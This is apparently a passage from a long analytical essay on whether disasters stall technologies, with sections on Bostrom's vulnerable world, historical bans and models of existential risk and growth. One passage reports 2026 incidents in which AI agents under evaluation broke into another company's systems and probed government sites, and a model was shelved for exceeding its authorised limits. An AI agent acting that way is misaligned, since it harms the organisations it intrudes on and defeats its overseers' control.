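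Commercial aviation has grown through hundreds of fatal crashes. Two of Britain's Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and other manufacturers built stronger aircraft. The Comet lost its lead, but jet travel expanded greatly. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Supersonic passenger travel, however, never recovered after a Concorde crash killed 113 people near Paris in 2000. The two airlines that flew Concorde retired their small and expensive fleets in 2003.

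### Why some industries recover

Whether customers had an alternative predicts which industries stalled after an accident better than the death toll does. Radiation from Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet nuclear power stalled, while airliner crashes have killed tens of thousands of people without stalling aviation. Utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors, and airship passengers could take a liner or, soon, an aeroplane. But many patients with inherited diseases had no treatment other than gene therapy, and nobody could cross an ocean in a day without flying.

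How well an industry was doing before the accident also matters. Aviation had growing demand and many manufacturers, so a disaster for one created an opening for another. American reactors, passenger airships and Concorde were already struggling to pay for themselves before their accidents. It is easy to blame their decline on the accidents alone, because a dramatic accident is more memorable than years of disappointing orders.

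Industries also differ in how quickly they can show that they have fixed a fault. Being 95% confident that the chance of an accident on each trial is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials with no accident. The world's airlines make around 40 million flights a year, so they could show in about a month that fatal accidents happen less than once in a million flights. Showing that meltdowns happen less than once in 10,000 years of operating one reactor would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 75 years for 400 reactors. A single aircraft model makes fewer flights than the whole industry, so showing that its fault is fixed takes longer, but experience still accumulates quickly. For reactors, people have to trust the engineers' calculations, which is harder after an accident.

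Finally, opponents need a way to put pressure on the industry. Reactors are large, take years to build and need permission at several stages, so a county or a court can stop one after its owner has spent billions. An airline, by contrast, can buy planes from another manufacturer or move them to another route. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these differences contributes, and *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) notes that only a handful of statistical studies exist even for nuclear power.

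### AI's possible Hindenburg

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, told The Guardian (2026) in February that a comparable disaster for AI was "very plausible", because companies under intense commercial pressure were releasing tools they had not tested enough. The News International's *Could global AI race end in ‘Hindenburg-style disaster’?* quotes him calling the airship "a dead technology from that point on". Rzeczpospolita's *„Moment Hindenburga”. Znany naukowiec ostrzega przed wyścigiem AI* lists his examples: a faulty update to self-driving cars, an AI-assisted attack that grounds the world's airlines, and an AI-caused collapse of a large company like that of Barings, the British bank brought down by a single trader's losses in 1995.

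His examples suggest that AI would be harder to stop than he implies. The fall of Barings led to tighter controls on traders, but banks went on trading. A bad update could stall self-driving cars, since human drivers are an obvious substitute, without affecting translation and programming tools. flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* makes a different objection, that AI already does serious harm without any loss of confidence. But the *Hindenburg* killed its victims in one place in front of cameras, and scattered harms may never produce a similar reaction.

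The events of summer 2026 were a partial test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and later incidents involved other targets. Commentators were alarmed. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, took the July break-in as a sign that the technology was "going rogue". In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the pace of improvement, and several of his rivals agreed. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, thought it was a bad sign that they agreed so quickly, since people rarely make rational decisions about something everyone has suddenly begun to discuss.

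The companies paused some of their work, but mostly for short periods. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's newest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026)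 said the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

By early October 2026 the AI industry had not stalled. The developers themselves had ordered the pauses, other companies were still releasing models, and there had been no wave of cancelled investment like the one that hit American reactors. The incidents were also a mild test of whether an accident can stall an industry, since they killed nobody and most people's own AI tools kept working. Three Mile Island killed nobody either, but it happened when the American reactor industry already had almost no new orders.

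AI is more like aviation than nuclear power in that demand is strong and many suppliers compete, and developers can correct some faults within days. But experience carries over less well than it does in aviation. A billion safe uses of one model are good evidence that it is safe in similar uses, but developers replace their models every few months, and a more capable one may fail in ways the old one could not. The data centres that train and run the models are more like reactors. They cost billions, need large amounts of electricity and depend on local permission, so a frightened public could slow their construction much more easily than it could stop people using existing software.

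## Whether restrictions after a catastrophe could stop progress everywhere

When accidents stalled nuclear power and airships, people burned coal or flew by aeroplane instead. If governments halted technology as a whole, people would have nothing to switch to. Governments would need a much stronger reason than a reactor accident, and much stronger powers to enforce the halt.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what governments would have to do if one possible invention were a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He argues that they would need intensive surveillance of individuals and a world body able to overrule states. He wants these powers so that research can safely continue, but whoever held them could also use them to stop it.

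### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. A government might have tried to ban nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without spreading the secret, and some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have worked it out. In his optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, people would have accepted the confiscation of glass and batteries, execution on the spot for possessing them, and constant police raids. They would have lived without electricity, mostly outside the cities. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make any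 more.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define this condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

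Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe, and the world could recover from such an event. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

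| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
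| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that surprises its careful inventors | A physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter |

Good scientists can miss dangers. In 1954 American physicists expected a test bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

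### Surveillance and world government

Type 1 creates the need for surveillance. Suppose that one person in a million would use a world-devastating weapon whatever the punishment. If *N* people are able to make one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

That is about 1% for 10,000 specialists, 63% for a million people and almost 100% for ten million. Background checks might be enough while only a few laboratories have the skill. Once ordinary people have it, the police would have to catch everyone who tried.

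Persuading people to be less destructive would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed could fall anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of one power, or about a tenth to a twentieth of that range.

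He illustrates effective policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can question the wearer or send a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output.

Policing individuals would not restrain governments, so Bostrom's second remedy is a world institution strong enough to stop states from using such weapons. It could also compel a reluctant state to police its own people. He notes that a single dominant superpower could do the same, which means the remedy does not have to be democratic or even lawful.

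### What a catastrophe would change

Few people would accept this today. Bostrom expects that to change after "spectacular warning shots". He thinks the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if several great cities had been destroyed. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, is some precedent for such a rapid change. The United States greatly expanded its surveillance powers within seven weeks, and some of those powers lapsed only in 2020.

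Fear has been much less effective at making states give up power to one another. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused. Bostrom himself points out that both superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. A catastrophe therefore seems more likely to produce many heavily policed states than one world government, unless it leaves a single state able to dominate the rest.

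Governments might get only hours or days of warning about a new danger, so Bostrom suggests that they could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", but a system built calmly might still be less dangerous than one built in a panic.

Either system could stop research in general. An official responsible for preventing the next black ball cannot know which experiments might lead to it, and would have the same incentive as a nuclear regulator to refuse permission. Bostrom rejects a general halt, which he says would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by discouraging cheaper ways to enrich uranium and funding better detection of disease outbreaks. Manheim compares civilisation to a robot exploring unknown ground, which can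 fall into a trap if it is reckless but will miss most of the rewards if it is too timid. A government in shock after a catastrophe may consider only the dangers of research and ignore its benefits.

The same powers could also keep a regime in place. In a "world in chains", one case of Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, a ruling group controls the whole world and nobody can remove it. Minardi (2020), in *The grim fate that could be ‘worse than extinction’*, notes that it took a world war to stop the Nazis, and asks how permanent their rule might have been if they had built the atomic bomb first.

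Ord divides dystopias by whether most, some or none of their inhabitants want them, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A research ban could pass through all three categories. Most people would probably want it just after the catastrophe, and later perhaps only the officials who ran it would. It could even continue after they stopped supporting it. The writer Scott Alexander, in an example cited on the forum, imagines a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks and join in killing anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to be the first to break it.

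However, a world in chains could still make technological progress. Its rulers might want better computers, weapons and medicine. North Korea, which the forum offers as a local example, has developed nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. A permanent regime would stop progress only if it wanted to, or if its methods made good research impossible.

### Doubts about the hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the idea seriously but finds several weaknesses. One is that nobody can test it in the usual way, because a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would show that such inventions exist, but not that civilisation had been almost bound to find one. The hypothesis also covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. Nielsen adds that Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic condition mostly by what it lacks,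 and that terms such as "governance" might have no clear meaning for forms of life very different from humans.

His most useful criticism of the coloured balls is that a technology's danger depends on what else people have. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn, and a virus is less dangerous to people whose immune systems can recognise it. An invention that would be a black ball today might be a grey one after another 20 years of work on vaccines. A general halt to research would therefore also stop the work that makes dangerous inventions safer.

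Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that even with today's weak controls, civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach a point where its destruction is nearly inevitable. He thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, drastic controls would have serious drawbacks and provide very little protection.

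### The Ming voyages

China's ocean voyages are a well-known example of something stopped by policy without a disaster. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions for the Ming emperors, some of which reached East Africa. The court then stopped sending them. Historians disagree about why, but they often mention the expense, the Mongol threat in the north and a struggle between the palace eunuchs who favoured the voyages and the officials who did not. *Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this political decision did more damage to China's progress than war, plague or famine.

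That is too strong, because the court had ended a state programme and left most Chinese technology alone. The Ming bans on private sea trade, which people often blame too, began in 1371, before the first voyage. Sandberg calls their content, length and effect "highly debatable", since successive governments applied them with varying strictness, using them against pirates and rebels or to control trade. Smuggling was widespread, and in 1567 the court legalised much of the private trade. The great fleets never returned, and Europeans came to dominate long-distance sailing. The episode shows that one government can abandon a technology it leads in, but is poor evidence that a government can stop progress in general.

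### What happened to other bans

Sandberg's survey covers many narrower restrictions. The table gives some of them, with a few details of how they ended.

| Restriction | Who enforced it | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine in Canada | The national government, after lobbying by the dairy industry | 1886 to 1949, with a break from 1917 to 1923 | A wartime butter shortage, and later a court ruling |
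| Export of strong encryption from the United States | The US government | Most of the 1990s | People could easily copy the code and send it abroad |
| US federal money for research that destroys human embryos | Congress | Since 1996 | Private and state money kept the research going |
| Biological weapons | The states that signed a treaty, without inspectors | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
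| Changing the weather as a weapon | The states that signed a treaty | Since the late 1970s | Still holds, and nobody has made it militarily useful |
| Blinding laser weapons | The states that signed a treaty | Since 1998 | Still holds, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle |
| Cloning people | Most national governments | Since soon after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996 | Still holds, with very little demand |

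The bans that lasted mostly covered things that few people wanted. Sandberg finds that restrictions also work better when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. This helps explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons. The treaty against biological weapons lacked these advantages. The Soviet plant that leaked anthrax in 1979 was operating four years after the treaty came into force.

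A ban on technological progress would fail all these tests. Nearly everyone wants some new technology, many kinds of research need only a small room or a computer, and almost 200 governments would have to agree. The ban would also have to last through shortages far worse than Canada's lack of butter, such as one caused by a new crop disease that only new research could stop.

But research is easier to suppress than the use of a technology. Sandberg explains that researchers usually work openly and want to obey the law, while criminals are already breaking it. Drug laws drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, even though recreational use remained widespread. Research on psychedelics has only recently begun to recover. When the US government ordered inventors to keep certain patents secret, fewer people built on those inventions, even after it lifted the orders. Progress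 depends on thousands of people publishing their results, but an attack may need only one secret laboratory. A worldwide ban that some people evade could therefore stop most progress without preventing the next catastrophe.

### Rivals who carry on

Competition between states is the main reason to doubt that any ban could last. A country that gives up a useful technology falls behind its neighbours, and eventually changes course or loses to them. Japan severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s until American warships forced it to open ports in the 1850s. The Soviet Union effectively outlawed modern genetics in 1948, but biologists elsewhere carried on, and Soviet officials restored the subject in the mid-1960s. *Why safety is not safe* argues that Europe escaped China's fate because it was divided, so no single court could cancel exploration for the whole continent.

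The essay also gives the counterargument that, although progress has so far always been able to continue somewhere else, globalisation may soon leave "no more outside". A world government would leave no outside at all. Bostrom worries that if such a government fell under the control of a harmful ideology, it might never let anyone try an alternative, so nobody could see that another system worked better.

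Cheap surveillance would help each government enforce a ban on its citizens, but the government could still break the ban in secret, so surveillance alone would not stop progress everywhere. Bostrom suggests that better monitoring might make treaties between states easier to check, which would help rivals keep a common ban. But he thinks it could just as well make conflict worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with great control over their own people.

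Nielsen is reluctant to accept surveillance on this scale and suspects there are other solutions. If it became necessary, he would want "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that the system protected people's liberties, including the freedom to do most science. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet has done relatively little harm. He finds it encouraging that few surveillance systems have had outside oversight or effective competition, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. But Apple has competitors and operates under laws it did not write. A world authority would have neither check unless its founders divided its powers from the start.

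### What a lasting halt would need

Suppose that *n* states could each restart research on their own, and that each has a probability *q* of abandoning the ban in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that the ban survives everywhere for *t* years is

(1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ

If 20 such states each have a 1% chance of giving up the ban each year, it has less than a 2% chance of lasting 20 years. Under a single world authority with the same 1% chance, the ban would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, but less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the authority's yearly chance of giving up would have to stay below about 0.07%.

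Each state's decision would depend on what the others did. Their threats might deter a wavering government from breaking the ban, but once one state had broken it successfully, the rest would have a strong reason to follow. A world authority might also become harder to remove as its surveillance improved, and then the 1% would fall over time. For the halt to last, its leaders would have to pass on power for centuries without any faction deciding that it could gain from new technology. They would also have to train enough engineers to keep the surveillance running while preventing those engineers from inventing anything.

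A catastrophe could frighten people enough to begin such a halt, but the fear would fade as those who lived through the event died. The halt would then depend on an authority that had no rivals, could detect small-scale research, and did not need new inventions itself. No past government has met all three conditions. An industry stall, such as a worldwide ban on one dangerous line of research, is much easier to imagine, and so is a severe setback, such as a general slowdown that lasts for decades.

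## How risks add up over time and across fields, and whether slowing down helps

People who want to slow technology down usually hope to make a catastrophe less likely. Whether slowing down helps depends on how risks add up, because nuclear weapons and other existing dangers remain while new technology is delayed, and even a small yearly risk becomes large if it lasts long enough.

The usual starting point is the hazard rate, the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving *t* years is

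S(*t*) = exp(−cumulative risk over *t* years)

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to 0.1 over a century, which gives a 90% chance of survival. Over 1,000 years it adds up to 1, and the chance falls to 37%. Over 10,000 years the chance is about 1 in 22,000. No constant rate above zero lets a civilisation survive indefinitely, so the rate has to fall fast enough to keep the total finite. The table compares three civilisations that all start at 0.1% a year.

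| Hazard rate | Survival after 1 century | After 10 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Half as high in the second century, a third as high in the third, and so on | 90% | 75% | 47% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative risk stays finite. In the second row, the rate falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. In the third row, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so the cumulative risk never exceeds 0.2.

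### Biology, AI and energy together

The hazard rates for different causes add. Published forecasts differ too much to settle what the rates are, so suppose, for illustration, that biology and AI each carry a risk of 0.1% a year and energy 0.01%. The total is 0.21% a year, and the chance of surviving a century is 81%. Halving the biology risk would raise that chance to 85%, while removing the energy risk would raise it only to 82%.

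Making one field safe removes only that field's risk, which may be too little to offset a rise in another's. If AI's catastrophe rate rose by half, even a perfectly safe energy industry would offset only a fifth of the increase. Making a field safe also improves the chance of survival more when the other fields are safe. With the rates above, removing the biology risk would raise the chance of surviving the century from 81% to 90%. If AI's rate were 1% a year, removing the biology risk would raise that chance only from 33% to 36%.

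The smallest risk may still deserve money first. If halving the biology risk cost $10 billion a year, each billion would remove 0.005 percentage points of yearly risk. If eliminating the energy risk cost $1 billion a year, that billion would remove 0.01 points, twice as much. The cheapest measures run out, so it makes sense to spend each additional dollar in whichever field it would reduce risk the most.

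Counting the same event twice makes the total risk too high. An epidemic that someone designed with an AI model could count under biology or AI, but not both. Using an average risk can also mislead. If the total seems equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.4% a year, the average is 0.21%. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 42%, compared with 12% if the rate were certainly 0.21%. Nearly all of that 42% comes from the possibility that the risk is already as low as 0.02%.

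### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposed that AI could raise consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with a historical US average of about 2%, and that each year of using it carried a fixed chance of killing everyone.

In his model, people should keep using AI until

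value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, and using AI is worthwhile for now. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop using AI.

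How long people should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

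If the risk is 2% a year, the right side of the equation is 5, which is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Nobody can estimate the danger of future AI precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, yet when γ is 1, that difference determines whether people should use the AI for 40 years or not at all.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI is a one-time gamble. Either it kills everyone immediately or people enjoy the benefits from then on. Jones also lets AI improve medicine enough to halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

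| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate unchanged | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies hardly any more risk than 10% growth does, because people already have nearly all the well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify much more risk because they reduce the chance of dying, which extinction risk increases.

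In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk approaches zero as people give distant generations more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because all those generations would live longer too. That figure is so high partly because Jones assumes births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

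These high figures depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. For an individual, both mean a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would judge extinction much worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. Anyone who holds that view would set lower limits.

The model also allows only two choices, using AI now or going without. Jones notes that people could spend money on making AI safer or wait until it is. Houlden (2024) extended the model to estimate how long a pause should last, in a post that reuses the title *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and his corrected results favor a pause in some cases where the originals did not. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, listed in the slides for his talk *Artificial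 Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

### Time spent in danger

In Jones's model, a world without AI faces no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe in this way. If a risky technology already exists, stagnation is risky too.

They distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from remaining at a given level of technology, as people do when they live with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from the step to a new level, such as the first run of an experiment nobody fully understands. If all risk is state risk, each level of technology contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the years people spend there:

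cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (hazard rate × years at that level)

Suppose the world must pass through a period of technological development with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and will be safe afterwards. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of getting through is 82%. At twice the speed, it lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90%. At half the speed, it lasts 200 years and the chance falls to 67%. If development stops partway, the world never reaches safety.

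The result holds even if the hazard rate rises before it falls. Speeding up would then bring the most dangerous years sooner, and people would see the danger growing, but they would spend fewer years in it. The result applies only to lasting gains, because a boom that takes the world to a more dangerous level and then collapses adds risk without bringing safety any closer.

If no safe level exists, a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration cannot make it more likely. They acknowledge, however, that faster growth may make it happen sooner. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore reasonably prefer slower growth.

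The danger of halting technological progress also depends on where today's risk comes from. Ord attributes more than half of the existential risk over the next hundred years to AI, mostly to systems that nobody has built yet, and estimates a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. If people could freeze technology today and nuclear war were the only remaining threat, civilisation would last an average of 1,000 centuries at that rate. A halt might therefore be quite safe for a long time, even though it would eventually be fatal.

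A permanent halt would itself end technological progress. Whether a temporary halt helps depends on what people do with the time. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes a choice between two sets of risks, and leaves open whether to speed everything up, favour protective technologies or stop.

### Whether wealth makes people safer

Acceleration helps only if the world eventually becomes safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect because of rising wealth. As people get richer, they gain less from each additional purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more for protection.

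In their model, technology *A* sets how much people could consume, and *x* is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for services such as pandemic detection or by doing without dangerous products. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k* is a constant. New technology increases the danger if people do nothing, and giving up consumption reduces it. Since consumption *C* equals *A* × *x*, the same formula becomes

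hazard rate = *k* × *A*^(α−β) × *C*^β

If β is larger than α, people can hold their consumption steady, put all additional output into safety and become safer as technology advances. If it isn't, the hazard rate cannot fall to zero unless consumption does. In the original version of the paper, Aschenbrenner similarly conceded that people may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy increases risk steeply and returns to safety research diminish quickly.

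When β is larger than α, the best policy can produce what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, named after the theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. The hazard rate first rises because people adopt dangerous technologies without giving up anything for safety. It falls once they are rich enough to start making sacrifices for safety. The fall is fast enough to make permanent survival possible only if γ, the number from Jones's model, is above 1.

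In their example, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard rate is 0.1%. The hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would raise the chance by about three points. So even in a model where faster growth is always safer, fairly modest safety work can improve the odds of survival more than a large acceleration.

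Safety in this example is also expensive. Long-run consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, and people devote an ever larger share of what they could consume to protection. A milder version of this trend may already be under way. Clancy gives evidence that rich countries have shifted towards safety, including a rising share of research money for health and higher costs of complying with health, safety and environmental rules since 1970.

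People who pay for medicine protect themselves and their families, but money spent on preventing extinction protects everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so each person and each country has a reason to leave it to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the figure leaves out a great deal, including the cost of safety rules, but it suggests that people are not yet willing to pay to reduce this kind of risk on a large scale.

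Military competition is another problem for the wealth argument. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive governments to build dangerous weapons no matter how much their citizens consume. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear arsenals while becoming much richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a single planner who makes the best choice for everyone, but rival governments may each want more safety and still fail to get it.

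### When faster growth is more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a clear counterexample to their own argument, in which some safety measures arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. For example, rival governments may need decades to build enough trust for a treaty, whatever happens in laboratories.

In the counterexample, these measures reduce the hazard rate in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*k*. Together they give

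hazard rate ∝ (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2)

If *k* is below 1, the cumulative risk is finite and permanent survival is possible. If faster growth pushes *k* above 1, catastrophe becomes certain. Suppose *t* is in centuries and the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year. With *k* at 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 82%. With *k* at 1.5, the chance of surviving is 63% over ten centuries, about 0.2% over a thousand centuries, and zero over an unlimited time. The hazard rate falls every year in both cases, so people could easily believe they were becoming safe even with *k* at 1.5.

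Transition risk is another reason for caution. If ten future experiments each carry a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is about 90%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Speed matters only if it changes the risk of each experiment, as it could if laboratories that hurry have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

Suppose that doubling the speed of progress through some stretch of technology halves the state risk but doubles the transition risk. The best speed then depends on which risk is larger today.

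| Cumulative risk at today's speed | Survival at half speed | At today's speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0.2, transition 0.05 | 65% | 78% | 82% |
| State 0.05, transition 0.2 | 82% | 78% | 65% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". The safest rate is positive in both rows of the table, since stopping growth would leave the world exposed to state risk forever. But in the second row it is half of today's rate, so the case for continuing growth does not establish that growth should speed up.

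The argument about time spent in danger concerns a speed-up of all technologies together. It does not show what happens if AI alone goes faster or slower. Some commentators have missed this distinction. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth can increase transition risk, yet it concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* draws on the paper to warn that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

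A pause in AI is worthwhile only if it reduces AI's own risk by more than the risk that builds up from other technologies in the meantime. Suppose that safe advanced AI would eliminate the biology and energy risks in the earlier example, which together come to 0.11% a year. Delaying it by five years would add about 0.55 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if developers used those years to reduce AI's own risk from 5% to 4%, but it would only add risk if they made no progress on safety.

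That comparison leaves out the people whom better medicine could have saved. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, as in Jones's more optimistic case, a five-year delay would lead to extra deaths equal to about 2.5% of the population. Jones treats this as equally bad as a 2.5% chance of extinction, and the pause would no longer be worthwhile. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might still support it, because extinction, unlike these deaths, would end humanity's future.

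### Thorstad's doubt about future safety

The case for hurrying through danger assumes that the danger is temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the common term "time of perils" for such a period, in which humanity either becomes secure or perishes. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges people who believe risk is high today but expect an enormous future if humanity survives the next century or two.

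Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* per century and never changes. People who survive this century can then expect a total of 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk therefore saves, on average,

*r* × 1/*r* = 1 century

If the risk *r* is the same in every century, removing this century's risk is worth the same whether *r* is 1% or 20%. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent, but it also makes it likelier that something else will end humanity soon afterwards. If the risk instead falls from 20% in this century to 0.1% in every later one, survivors can expect about 1,000 more centuries, and removing this century's risk adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Almost all of that value depends on the fall in risk, so Thorstad asks what reason there is to expect one.

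According to a summary of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, permanently eliminating every threat would be more valuable than anything else people could do, but any action today is very unlikely to keep risk extremely low for that long. A commenter on Thorstad's post objected that constant risk is a strange assumption, because a population of 10²⁰ should be much harder to wipe out than one of ten billion. This is a good reason to expect lower risk from disasters that stay in one place, but a weaker reason to expect it from an AI system that could follow people wherever they settled.

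Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the time of perils hypothesis has mostly lacked a strong defence, and offer the Kuznets curve as one. The curve gives a reason why risk would fall, whereas earlier writers had often just assumed that it would. But the reason depends on β being larger than α, and they choose those values to make their example work. No one has measured how much existential risk a given sacrifice prevents, or how much a given advance adds. Their model shows how a time of perils could end, but it is still reasonable to doubt, as Thorstad does, that it will.

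### Clancy on faster science

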